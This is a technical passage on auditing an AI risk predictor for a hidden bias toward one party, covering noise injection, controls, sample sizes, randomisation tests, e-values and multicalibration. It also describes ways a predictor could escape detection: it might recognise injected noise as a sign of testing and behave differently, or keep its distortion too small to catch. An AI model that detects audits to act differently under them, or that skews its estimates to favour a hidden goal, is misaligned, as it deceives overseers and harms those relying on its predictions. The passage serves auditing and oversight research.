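An auditor with access to the network itself can add random noise to its activations, the lists of numbers each layer computes as it processes text. The calculation of which answer would help A may be more delicate than the one that estimates the risk of a drum of solvent. If so, a little noise might disrupt the distortion before it disrupts the risk estimate, and the estimates for A would rise toward the correct probability. But noise might weaken a prejudice in the same way, so it can't replace stakes reversal.

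Another difficulty is that the network may recognise the noise. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight language models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They applied either dropout or Gaussian noise to the activations for a chosen sentence. Dropout sets each number to zero with a fixed probability and scales up the rest to compensate. Gaussian noise adds a random amount that averages zero. Developers sometimes use dropout during training, and some researchers add Gaussian noise to finished models. Each experiment used at least 1,000 samples, which keeps the standard error below 1.6 percentage points.

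In one experiment, eight models read two sentences and had to pick the disturbed one. Guessing would be right half the time. Once the disturbance was strong enough, all eight were right about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%. To check whether the models might pick the disturbed sentence whatever the question, the team also asked easy questions about content, such as which sentence was about animals. A model that always picked the disturbed sentence would get half of these wrong, but the models got at least 95% right over a range of strengths at which they could find the disturbance.

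The models also did fairly well when they read a single sentence and had to decide whether it had been disturbed. When the sentence was undisturbed, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest disturbances tested, most models answered yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and at least 95.9% for Gaussian noise. One model, Olmo3.1-32B, rarely answered yes, although it was good at picking the disturbed sentence out of two.

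Identifying the type of disturbance was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became steadily more accurate as both types got stronger. When the options were "masking" and "jitter", Qwen3-32B's accuracy on sentences with Gaussian noise reached 86.7%. The team then tried 50 control pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", and none produced the same pattern. According to the models' technical manuals, none of the eight was trained on either type of disturbance. Most of the other models could learn the difference from labelled examples in the prompt.

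Fornasiere and colleagues warn that a model might use dropout as a sign that it is in training, and behave differently there. An auditor who adds noise therefore risks revealing the test to the predictor. The researchers only asked models about the disturbance, so their experiments don't show that any model would act on it. The auditor could keep the noise too weak for the predictor to locate, but the limit varies widely between models. Qwen3-32B was still guessing the location when dropout removed 18% of the numbers, while the corresponding figure for Qwen3.8-27B was 1.2%. Noise that weak may also leave the distortion unchanged.

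### Placebo and positive controls

A good placebo for the freight credit is a rule of the same length that names the same suppliers and sum, but awards the credit by coin toss regardless of the estimate. The predictor with some of each fault should then return 0.28 for A and 0.32 for B, which reflect only its prejudice. The other two rules each move these answers by 3 points, in opposite directions.

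The placebo can reveal a false positive that the arithmetic alone would not. Suppose a predictor has only a prejudice, but the reversed rule is so confusing that the supplier's name no longer influences the answer. The estimates go from 0.25 and 0.35 under the normal rule to 0.30 and 0.30 under the reversed one, and the formula gives a directed distortion of 2.5 points. If an equally confusing placebo also produces 0.30 and 0.30, the rule's complexity is the more likely cause of the change.

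Tone matters as well as length. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether language models favour positive outcomes over negative ones when they estimate probabilities, and found a statistically significant skew in all 16 models. If one rule "rewards" the shipper and the other "punishes" it, such a skew could be mistaken for a distortion. The two freight rules therefore use the same words, with only "under 30%" and "30% or more" swapped.

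The auditor should look at the difference on each question as well as the average. *BeliefScope* (2026) measures separately how language models respond to evidence and to pressure. For one model, an instruction to resist pressure reduced the average shift in the direction of the pressure, but the total movement in its probabilities increased. Similarly, a predictor that favoured A on some questions and B on others could have an average distortion near zero, even though its answers would move more between the two rules than between two wordings of the placebo.

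If the test finds no bias, the auditor needs to know whether it could have detected one. The simplest positive control is a few lines of code that shift each of an ordinary predictor's answers 3 points in A's favour under the rule in force. If this doesn't raise the test's result by 3 points, the auditor has probably mixed up a sign or a label.

This checks the calculation but bypasses the network. A more demanding control is to fine-tune a copy of the predictor until it produces the shift itself. The developers train the copy on some wordings of the rules, and the auditor tests it on others. A second copy is instead trained to have a prejudice, giving low estimates for A under every rule. The test should find a directed distortion only in the first copy, and the auditor should not know which copy is which until the results are recorded.

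A successful positive control shows only that the test can detect distortions like the planted one. The developers create that distortion by training the predictor on stated rules, so it responds to stated rules. A distortion that arose by accident might respond only to stakes the predictor inferred from other details, such as the crate's destination or the time of year, and the test could miss it even if it caught every planted one.

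## The test statistic and the number of queries it needs

T is rarely exactly zero, even for a predictor that favours no outcome, because a finite number of random errors almost never cancel completely. To recognise a distortion, the auditor has to know how much T varies around zero by chance.

Suppose for now that the errors on different questions are independent and that the structured errors are unrelated to the stakes. The noise level, σ, is the standard deviation of s × error. (The same letter stood for a shuffle earlier.) Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of n such values has a variance of nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The standard error of T is the square root of this:

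standard error of T = σ/√n

With a few dozen questions or more, T also follows the bell-shaped normal distribution closely, provided that no single error dwarfs the rest.

### The sample-size formula

The auditor first chooses a threshold for the alarm. A normally distributed quantity lands more than 1.645 standard errors above its average 5% of the time, so a threshold of 1.645σ/√n gives a false positive rate of 5%. If the predictor has a directed distortion δ, T varies around δ instead of zero. For T to exceed the threshold 80% of the time, the threshold has to lie 0.842 standard errors below δ:

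1.645σ/√n = δ − 0.842σ/√n

Solving for n gives

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × σ²/δ² = 6.18 × σ²/δ²

The general formula is n = (z_α + z_β)² × σ²/δ², where z_α depends on the false positive rate and z_β on the power. Raising the power from 80% to 90% increases the factor (z_α + z_β)² from 6.18 to 8.57. A two-sided test, which also detects errors that work against A, has a factor of 7.85 at 80% power. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the two-sided version for comparing the scores of two language models, with an example in which detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions.

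### Three designs for the same distortion

Suppose the auditor wants to detect a distortion of one percentage point. The number of questions needed depends heavily on what the auditor compares the answers with.

Comparing the predictions with results is the easiest comparison to set up. If the correct probabilities are near 50%, each result is 0 or 1 with about equal chance, so its standard deviation from luck alone is 0.5. The formula gives 6.18 × 0.25/0.0001, or about 15,500 questions.

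Exact reference answers remove the noise that luck adds. If the predictor's own errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the auditor needs 6.18 × 0.0025/0.0001, or about 155 questions. That is a hundredth as many as without exact answers, because the standard deviation is ten times smaller.

Reversing the stakes reduces the number of queries further. A distortion of 0.01 moves the two answers in a pair apart by 0.02, and subtracting one from the other cancels everything they share. The remaining noise comes mostly from the wording of each rule, whose effect on the answer varies from crate to crate. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.03, the auditor needs 6.18 × 0.0009/0.0004, or about 14 pairs. With so few pairs, the auditor's estimate of the noise level is unreliable. Student's t-test allows for this by raising the threshold, which increases the number of pairs needed to about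 16.

| Comparison | Noise (standard deviation) | Needed for a distortion of 0.01 | Needed for a distortion of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no results near 50% | 0.5 | 15,500 questions | 1,550,000 questions |
| Exact reference answers | 0.05 | 155 questions | 15,500 questions |
| Reversed pairs | 0.03 for the difference | 14 pairs | 1,400 pairs |

In every design, detecting a distortion one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many questions, because the number needed is proportional to 1/δ². Repeating the same question does not replace asking new ones. Miller shows that averaging repeated answers reduces only the noise that varies from run to run, and the Scientist AI predictor has no such noise.

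These numbers apply to one outcome that the auditor has named in advance. A search over many outcomes needs a stricter threshold, and a predictor that deliberately limited its distortion might go undetected with any number of queries the auditor could feasibly make.

### Rare harms

Guardrails deal mostly with small probabilities, for which results are even less informative. Suppose each shipment in a large group has a 0.001 probability of an accident, and the predictor returns 0.0005. The carrier would have about twice as many accidents as it expected, but the error is only 0.05 percentage points.

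For a rare event, the variance of a result is about equal to its probability. It is therefore 0.0005 if the predictor is right and 0.001 if the true rate is twice as high. The auditor uses the first value to set the threshold and the second to work out the power:

n = (1.645 × √0.0005 + 0.842 × √0.001)²/0.0005² ≈ 16,000

In 16,000 cases, the auditor would expect 8 harmful shipments if the predictor were right and 16 if it had reported half the true risk. Raising an alarm at 13 or more would detect this understatement about 81% of the time. It would also produce a false alarm about 6% of the time when the predictor was right, slightly more than planned, because the normal distribution only roughly approximates such small counts.

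A record with no accidents doesn't confirm the predicted rate either. *Missing data as data* describes a rule of thumb that if an event never occurs in n cases, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/n. After 3,000 shipments without an accident, the true rate could still be 0.1%, twice the predicted rate.

### When to use log-odds

With good reference answers, the auditor can detect the same halving with far fewer questions by measuring errors in log-odds. Going from 0.001 to 0.0005 lowers the log-odds by about 0.69. If the predictor's other errors on such questions have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the formula gives about 13 questions.

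The choice of scale matters most when a test mixes common and rare events. Suppose the auditor asks 50 questions whose correct probabilities are near 50%, and the predictor's errors on them are random with a standard deviation of five points. Another 50 questions have correct probabilities of 0.1%, and the predictor halves its answer to each because a low answer helps A. On the probability scale, T is about 0.025 points with a standard error of 0.35 points, so the test would not detect the distortion. In log-odds, T is about 0.35 with a standard error of 0.07, nearly five standard errors from zero.

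Log-odds are the better scale when the probabilities range widely or when doubling a small risk matters as much as doubling a larger one. They work badly at the extremes, where an answer of one in a billion instead of one in a million shifts the log-odds by 6.9, although no carrier would treat the two shipments differently. A few answers like that could dominate T, and an answer of exactly zero has a log-odds of minus infinity. The auditor should therefore set a floor for the answers before looking at them. If the question is how many extra accidents to expect, the auditor should use the probability scale.

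Results have no usable log-odds, because each one is 0 or 1. The usual solution is logistic regression, which fits the log-odds of harm to many results at once. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *T-Cal*, describe a test of this kind that dates from 1958. It fits an intercept a and a slope b, which should be 0 and 1 for a calibrated predictor. The auditor can add a term for the stakes:

log-odds of harm = a + b × (log-odds of the answer) − δ × s

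The fitted δ estimates the directed distortion, while a and b account for general pessimism or overconfidence. Changing the scale doesn't add information, so if a harm occurs in one case in a thousand, detecting from results that its predicted probability has been halved would still take more than 10,000 cases.

### A test that needs no model of the noise

So far the false positive rate has depended on a standard error, and therefore on assumptions about the noise. An auditor who assigned the stakes by coin toss does not need those assumptions.

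Suppose the auditor asks about six crates once each, and tosses a coin for each crate to decide whether the normal or the reversed rule applies. In percentage points, s × error is +3, +2, −1, +4, +1 and +2, for a total of 11. If the predictor ignores the rules, each error would have had the same size and sign under the other rule. Only the stakes signs were then random, and the auditor knows their probabilities because the coin tosses set them.

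The six coins could have landed in 64 equally likely ways. The auditor recalculates the total for each one while leaving the errors unchanged. The largest possible total is 13, when every error helps A. A total of 11 is possible in two ways, by reversing either of the one-point errors. So the probability of getting a total of 11 or more by chance is 3/64, or 4.7%. Statisticians call this probability a p-value and the procedure a randomisation test. Four crates are too few for a 5% test, since the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or 6.25%. With hundreds of crates, a computer draws several thousand combinations at random instead of listing them all.

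The calculation is valid even if the errors are lopsided, if one is enormous, or if they all come from the same flaw. It is also valid with a poor reference, as long as whoever supplied it didn't know how the coins landed. A reference that is always four points too high makes T noisier but can't bias it toward A, because the coin flips determine which direction helps A.

The auditor may reshuffle only what was assigned at random. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, illustrate this with an Australian trial in which six hospital wards lost their weekend allied health services, one ward a month in random order, to test whether patients then stayed longer. Reshuffling the order, which had 720 possibilities, gave a p-value of 0.083 for the simple difference in length of stay. Reshuffling the patients' admission months or wards gave p-values that rounded to zero, but nobody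 had assigned patients to months or wards at random, and wards with different specialties naturally have different lengths of stay.

An auditor who compares A's ordinary shipments with B's has the same problem, since nobody tossed a coin to decide who shipped what. If one toss set the rule for a batch of 100 crates, the auditor has to reverse the signs of the whole batch together.

The exact guarantee also covers only the strict hypothesis that the rule changes no answer. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) stresses that it doesn't extend to the weaker hypothesis that the average effect is zero. The difference matters for reversed pairs, because a predictor without memory that ignored the rules would give identical answers to both copies, so any gap disproves the strict hypothesis. But the gap may come from the wording, and the auditor wants to know whether the gaps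 favour A on average. Ritzwoller and Romano (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, explain that a suitable statistic can make tests of the weaker hypothesis approximately valid in large samples. The usual choice is T divided by its estimated standard error, with both recomputed for every reshuffled version.

### When questions are related

When the auditor hasn't randomised each question separately, related questions can make a sample look far more informative than it is. Suppose the auditor asks 10,000 questions in 100 equal groups, and each group covers the shipments under one contract. If the predictor has misread a contract, all 100 of its answers about that contract may be wrong in the same direction.

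Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the values of s × error for two questions in the same group, and m the number of questions per group. The variance of T is then larger than for independent questions by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8

The 10,000 questions therefore give about as much information as 10,000/20.8, or 480, independent ones. With a noise level of 0.05, the smallest distortion the auditor can detect with 80% power rises from about 0.12 points to 0.57 points. To detect much smaller distortions, the auditor needs more contracts. More questions about the same contracts would barely help, since 100 groups with this correlation can never give more information than 100/0.2, or 500, independent questions.

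The auditor doesn't have to know ρ. They can subtract T from each value of s × error, add up the results within each group, square the group totals and add the squares together. Dividing the square root of this sum by n gives the clustered standard error. On one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that it was about three times the ordinary standard error, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

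Paraphrases of the same question also form a group. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested whether fine-tuning changes how readily models seek extra resources, using 30 questions in six wordings each. Kaplan treated the 180 prompts as 30 independent units. The study also included a null test that would suit the carrier's auditor, in which the same model answers everything twice. The true difference is then zero, so about 5% of the 95% confidence intervals should exclude zero, and 2 of 40 did. Far more than that would have meant the standard errors were too small.

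### Showing that a distortion is small

When T stays below the threshold, the predictor may be neutral, or the test may have been too small or too noisy to detect the distortion. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes concluding from such a result that there is no effect as one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science.

A test can show that a distortion is below a tolerance, but not that it is exactly zero. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of patients with back pain, who report feeling slightly better only when their score on a 100-millimetre scale changes by at least 9 millimetres. Researchers can therefore treat two therapies as equivalent if they can rule out a difference that large. The carrier might likewise decide that a distortion under one percentage point would not affect who wins the market. It should choose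 the tolerance before seeing the answers, because otherwise it could pick one that the predictor meets.

The auditor then calculates an upper confidence bound:

upper bound = T + 1.645 × standard error

If the true distortion were at or above the tolerance, the bound would fall below it no more than 5% of the time. The alarm and the bound answer different questions, so the results can combine in several ways. With a noise level of five points and a tolerance of one point:

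| Questions | T, in points | Alarm? | Upper bound, in points | Shown to be below one point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | 0.2 | No | 0.86 | Yes |
| 155 | 0.5 | No | 1.16 | No |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.38 | Yes |

In the middle row, the auditor has neither found a distortion nor ruled out one that matters. The predictor in the bottom row almost certainly favours A, but by less than the carrier cares about.

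To rule out distortions against A as well, the auditor calculates a lower bound, T − 1.645 × standard error, and checks that it is above minus one point. This is the method of two one-sided tests. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) provides a guide to the method and a spreadsheet.

The sample-size formula also works for the upper bound, with the tolerance in place of δ. If the predictor has no distortion, the auditor needs 155 questions for an 80% chance of showing that any distortion is below a tolerance of one point. If the true distortion is half a point, the gap between it and the tolerance is half as wide, so the auditor needs about 620.

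An auditor with a prior probability of distortion may prefer a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. It is one of the alternatives in Halsey (2025), *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*. In the top row, a T of 0.2 is about 6.4 times as probable with no distortion as with a distortion of one point. If these were the only two possibilities and the auditor began with a 1% probability of distortion, the result would lower that probability to about 0.16%.

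A bound applies only to the conditions of the test. Kaplan fine-tuned one model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a copy fine-tuned only on good advice. When the models reasoned before answering, the model trained on harmful advice turned down extra resources 1.2 percentage points less often than the copy, with a 95% interval from 3.2 points less often to 1.4 points more often. An evaluator could have used this interval to rule out a five-point drop. But with reasoning switched off, the same model turned down extra resources 30 points less often than the copy.

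### Checking as the answers come in

The 5% false positive rate holds only if the auditor checks T once, and the carrier will not want to wait for 15,500 results before doing so. Running a two-sided 5% test at five evenly spaced points, and stopping at the first alarm, raises its false positive rate to about 14%. If the auditor recalculates T after every shipment indefinitely, a false alarm is eventually certain.

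An e-value makes continuous checking safe. It is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be thought of as the payoff from betting £1, at fair odds, that the predictor isn't neutral.

The auditor assigns the stakes by coin toss, so each error of a neutral predictor is equally likely to help A or B. The auditor starts with £1 and multiplies it by 1.2 whenever an error helps A and by 0.8 whenever one helps B. For a neutral predictor, the expected multiplier is 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance of the capital ever reaching £20 is at most 1/20. The auditor can therefore check after every answer and raise the alarm at £20, with a false positive rate of at most 5% over the whole life of the predictor.

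If a distortion gives each error a 60% chance of helping A, the capital grows by about 2% per question in the long run and reaches £20 after roughly 150 questions on average. If the chance is 80%, it takes about 30 questions. A fixed-size test would also need about 150 questions to detect the 60% distortion with 80% power, so being able to stop early adds few questions here. This simple bet ignores the size of the errors, which a more elaborate bet could use.

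*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) develops e-values for testing weather forecasts, with bets that adapt to the errors seen so far. In simulations with 360 forecasts, these tests had about as much power as established ones if they could stop early, and less if they used only the final value.

Their data also show why the running total is worth watching. One-day wind forecasts at Schwerin in Germany looked well calibrated over the whole period, and the final e-value was close to zero. But by the end of 2011 the e-value had passed 10 million. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the bias later changed direction. A predictor that favoured A one year and B the next could also look well calibrated when both years are assessed together.

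The auditor needs a higher threshold when results arrive late, because several forecasts are always waiting for their results. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) multiplies the threshold for forecasts k steps ahead by 2.718 × ln(k), which raises it from 20 to about 60 for forecasts three steps ahead.

### What general calibration tests detect

An auditor could try a ready-made calibration test that ignores the stakes. T-Cal, by Lee and colleagues, is among the most thorough. It sorts the answers into bins by stated probability and compares the average answer in each bin with the frequency of the event. It then squares the differences, adds them up, and corrects for the differences that even a calibrated predictor has. Because errors can cancel within a wide bin, T-Cal repeats the procedure with narrower and narrower bins. It can therefore detect a predictor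 whose answers are too high around 20%, too low around 30% and too high again around 40%, a pattern that the older test of intercept and slope could easily miss.

This generality requires a larger sample. T is a single average in a direction fixed in advance, so detecting an effect a tenth as large takes 100 times as many questions. T-Cal tests for a curve of unknown shape. For yes-or-no events, if the calibration error can't change faster than some fixed rate as the stated probability changes, detecting an error a tenth as large takes about 316 times as many questions. Lee and colleagues prove that if the curve can be arbitrarily jagged, no test based on answers and results can guarantee detection, however large the sample. For any test with a 5% false positive rate, there is a predictor with a calibration error of 0.1 that the test would detect no more than about 5% of the time.

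Such a test could not identify direction even with unlimited data. It would flag the noisy and slanted predictors equally often. (Each returns only two values, and Lee and colleagues use a simpler binomial test for such predictors.) Such a test would also pass the first carrier's 8% estimates, which were too low for A and too high for B but right on average.

Testing the questions with s = +1 separately from those with s = −1 would reveal the errors in the 8% estimates. But T-Cal squares the differences, which removes their signs, so the auditor would still have to check whether the estimates in each group were too high or too low.

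## Searching for a favoured outcome that nobody has named

The tests so far start from a suspicion, such as that the predictor favours A. An auditor without a suspicion has to search for the favoured outcome, which could be anything the carrier's decisions affect, such as the price of solvent, a strike at the port or the fortunes of a company the auditor has never heard of.

### Working through a list

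The auditor can write down candidate outcomes and calculate T for each one, using the same answers every time because only the signs of the stakes change. But if each test has a false positive rate of 5%, a list of a million candidates will produce about 50,000 false positives even when the predictor is neutral.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the candidates, so each test on that list gets a false positive rate of 0.05/1,000,000. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below 5% even if the candidates are related. The threshold rises from 1.645 standard errors to 5.33, and the factor in the sample-size formula rises from 6.18 to 38. With exact reference answers, a noise level of five points and a distortion of one point, the auditor needs:

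| Candidates on the list | Factor | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.18 | 155 |
| 1,000 | 22.4 | 560 |
| 1 million | 38 | 951 |
| 1 billion | 53.4 | 1,336 |

Testing a million candidate outcomes takes only about six times as many questions as testing one. The hard part is getting the right outcome onto the list and working out its stakes signs. A million candidates and 951 questions require 951 million signs, each a separate judgement.

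Some of those judgements will be wrong. If 80% of the signs are right and the mistakes are random, T averages 0.8δ − 0.2δ, or 0.6δ, and the auditor needs 2.8 times as many questions. If only half are right, T averages zero. The same arithmetic applies when the auditor tests for an outcome similar to the favoured one. A test for "A's profits rise" will probably detect a predictor that favours "A wins the market", because the two outcomes have the same stakes sign on most shipments.

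### Testing a whole class of rules

The auditor can also list rules that might generate the outcomes' stakes signs, without listing the outcomes themselves. The theory comes from work on discrimination. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) consider a problem similar to redlining, in which a lender's algorithm gives everyone in a poor community the same low score. They propose checking every group defined by a simple enough rule, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree.

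The weaker of two requirements, now called multiaccuracy, is that the average prediction in every group must be close to the average true probability. The stronger one, multicalibration, requires this separately for each predicted value, so among the members of a group who get a prediction of 9%, the average true probability must be close to 9%.

A stakes sign is a rule of this kind, because it splits shipments into two groups. If the average error in each group is at most one point in either direction, T is at most one point. A predictor that is multiaccurate for a class of rules therefore can't have a large T for any outcome whose stakes signs follow a rule in the class, even if nobody has thought of that outcome. It could still have a large T for an outcome whose signs follow some other rule. Failing the test doesn't prove that a predictor's errors favour an outcome, because the failure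 may be on a group such as refrigerated cargo, which need not match any outcome's stakes.

Multicalibration also detects errors that cancel within a group. Suppose the predictor understates A's risks near the carrier's 10% threshold and overstates them by the same amount where the estimate can't change the decision. The average error for A is zero, but A's shipments with an estimate of 9% cause harm more than 9% of the time.

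Recent papers write a rule as a function h that is +1 or −1 for each shipment. For each predicted value v, the tester averages h × (v − result) over all shipments, counting zero for those with other predictions. The multicalibration error is the largest sum of the absolute values of these averages for any h in the class. If the class includes the stakes sign, using it as h and adding the averages without taking absolute values gives T measured against results, so T can't exceed the multicalibration error.

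As with the Bonferroni correction, the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, but the general method's computing time grows in direct proportion to the number of rules. Suppose each shipment has 1,000 yes-or-no features, and each rule takes a majority vote of nine of them, with each feature counting for or against. There are about 1.4 × 10²⁴ such rules. In the example above, about 3,200 questions would be enough to test them all, but a computer that tried a billion rules a second would need 43 million years.

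Multicalibration also takes more data than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that if the number of groups may grow as the tolerated error shrinks, a developer needs about 1,000 times as many examples to cut the error to a tenth. The same reduction takes about 100 times as many for ordinary calibration or for a small fixed set of groups.

### Why there may be no shortcut

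An algorithm might find the right rule without trying them all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that this search is closely tied to a problem called weak agnostic learning. "Learning" means using examples to find a rule that predicts labels. It is "agnostic" because no rule in the class has to fit the labels perfectly, and "weak" because the learner only has to do somewhat better than chance. If some rule in the class has a correlation with the labels above a set level, the learner must return a rule, possibly from outside the class, whose correlation is above a second, lower level.

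The auditor's search has this form if the labels are the predictor's errors. For instance, if some rule in the class has a T of two points, the learner might have to return a rule with a T of at least half a point.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a link in both directions between building a multicalibrated predictor and weak agnostic learning. A developer with a fast weak agnostic learner can use it to find and correct a predictor's errors until no sizeable ones remain. Conversely, a developer with a fast way to build multicalibrated predictors can solve any learning problem by applying it to the problem's labels and rounding the predictions to plus or minus one. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that auditing a finished predictor is also equivalent to agnostic learning.

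Agnostic learning is known to be hard. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the time needed for some classes of rules must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of rules. This is a worst-case result, and ordinary machine learning often finds patterns without a theorem to guarantee it. If the search does produce a rule, the auditor can easily confirm the alarm by testing that one rule on new questions. The hardness mainly weakens a pass, because the algorithm may have missed the rule.

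Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, shows that some of the difficulty remains even with a perfect search tool. The tool takes a list of shipments with a weight for each and returns the rule in the class with the largest weighted sum. With the errors as weights, a single call finds the rule with the largest T. Multicalibration error is harder because it uses absolute values, so the auditor has to guess, for each predicted value, whether the rule's sum of errors there is positive or negative. Trying every combination for a predictor with 20 possible values takes 2²⁰ calls, or about a million. Okoroafor proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can even approximate this error for every class.

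The swap error is a stricter measure that is easier to compute. It allows a different rule for each predicted value, so the auditor can search each value separately, which takes 40 calls in this example. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so if the swap error is low, the ordinary error is low too.

Okoroafor adds that, for some classes, building a new multicalibrated predictor is easier than measuring the error of an existing one. So the carrier could repair its predictor without first proving that anything was wrong. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that such repairs barely reduce accuracy and often improve it. But repairs based on results can move a Scientist AI predictor away from the posterior, as in the example of the biased newspapers.

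### Telling real results from simulated ones

The four levels of access in *Outcome Indistinguishability* fit into the same theory. A tester who sees shipments and results but not the predictions can enforce multiaccuracy, and one who also sees the predictions can enforce multicalibration. For example, suppose a test flags every shipment that is A's and does harm. It will flag real and simulated results equally often only if the predictor is right about A on average.

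A tester who can put new questions to the predictor can do much more. The paper's main example is counting cliques, or groups of people who all know each other. To count the cliques of ten, the tester can count the cliques of nine among each person's acquaintances, add up the counts and divide by ten. So a tester who can't count cliques of ten unaided can ask the predictor about cliques of nine, check those answers in a similar way, and then use them to check its answer about cliques of ten. The paper uses such chains of checks to prove that some of these tests, though fast themselves, defeat every fast predictor. It concludes that auditors of risk scores should be able to query the algorithm, not just see its past predictions.

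A program can learn the tests, so the auditor doesn't have to write them by hand. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) trains a program on held-out data to tell real results from simulated ones. If the program succeeds on cases it hasn't seen, the predictor's probabilities are wrong somewhere, but it may still be unclear whom the errors help.

### Protecting the people who use the predictions

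Another way to limit the search is to consider only errors that affect decisions. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call a predictor decision-calibrated if people who act on its predictions suffer, on average, the losses the predictions led them to expect, and can't do better by switching to a decision rule designed for different losses. Full calibration over many possible outcomes can require an infeasible amount of data, but decision calibration is feasible when people choose among a limited number of actions. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) shows that for a decision with m actions, trusting the forecast is the safest policy if it passes m tests. The carrier has two actions, so it would check the average error among the shipments it releases and among those it holds.

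This protects the carrier, but not B. Suppose A and B ship equally often, the carrier still releases anything under 10%, and the predictor returns only two values:

| Estimate | Correct probability for A | Correct probability for B | Average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 11% | 7% | 9% | Release |
| 11% | 13% | 9% | 11% | Hold |

The carrier gets exactly the number of accidents it expects, but it releases A's shipments at 11% risk and holds B's at 9%. T is two points in A's favour. Decision calibration misses this because it covers only rules that depend on the prediction, as Zhao and colleagues point out, and here the distortion depends on the supplier.

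A newer measure, the Calibration Decision Loss, removes the need to name the decision. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) defines it as the most that anyone could lose by trusting the predictions, over every decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. It therefore covers users nobody has thought of, but it can't reveal an unknown beneficiary because, like other scores based only on answers and results, it is the same for the noisy and slanted predictors.

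Even so, looking at decisions can help focus a test. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) observes that weather forecasts need good calibration only in the range where a user's choice could change. The auditor could likewise restrict T to shipments whose reference answers are near the 10% threshold.

### Fitting a goal to the errors

The auditor can also collect errors and look for a goal that explains them. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A "device" reacts to each situation in a fixed way, while an "agent" usually picks the best action for some goal. The paper's program starts with a probability of one half for each kind and updates by Bayes' rule.

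The researchers tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to one. They also favoured the agent explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because few aimless paths would have got there. A triangle that changed its target halfway looked like a device until the researchers allowed for changes of goal. An auditor may need the same allowance for a predictor that favours A one year and B the next.

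For the carrier, the device explanation would be a table of average errors for each supplier and type of cargo. The agent explanation would be a shift of δ toward some outcome. Suppose the predictor has a distortion of one point, the noise level is five points, and the table explains none of the distortion. Each new question then multiplies the odds in favour of the true goal by about 1.02 on average. Over 1,000 questions, the odds grow by a factor of about 485 million. If the auditor began by spreading the probability evenly over a million goals, that reduces the final odds to about 485 to one. Luck can easily change such odds by a factor of several hundred in either direction, so the auditor would want more questions.

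MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the idea into a score. They find the goal that best predicts the system's choices, allowing for any level of skill, and measure how much better that goal predicts the choices than random guessing. A mouse that moves toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69. A system that can't affect an outcome always scores zero for that outcome.

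In one of their experiments, a simulated agent had to reach a target region while avoiding a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the target, the agent's score for that goal fell, because reaching an easy target is weak evidence of trying. Similarly, if A would almost certainly win the market anyway, its victory is weak evidence about the predictor, so the auditor has to look at the predictor's errors.

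### Overfitting and fresh questions

A flexible enough set of goals will fit any pattern of errors. If the auditor could choose a separate stakes sign for each question after seeing the errors, every error would count as helping. Even for a neutral predictor, T would then equal the average size of the errors, which is about four points when the noise level is five. MacDermott and colleagues make the general point that any system that always acts the same way in the same situation looks perfectly goal-directed if its goal can be to take exactly the actions it takes. They avoid this by leaving the system's own actions out of the possible goals, and mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative.

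Even with a fixed list of candidates, an auditor who searches and tests on the same questions can be misled. With a million unrelated candidates and 155 questions, the best-fitting candidate for a neutral predictor will have a T of about two points by luck. On 155 new questions, the same candidate's T will average zero. So the auditor should search on one set of questions and test the winner on another. That test covers only one candidate, so it doesn't need the Bonferroni correction for a million.

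The auditor needs to be just as careful when the search takes several rounds and each round depends on the last. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues face this problem when they repair a predictor, because each correction changes which groups they check next. Drawing new data for every round is safe but requires a lot of data. Instead, they have the algorithm submit a guess for each group's average. If the guess is close, the algorithm receives only confirmation of that. If not, it receives the average with a little noise added. These answers reveal so little about the particular sample that the algorithm can reuse the sample for many rounds.

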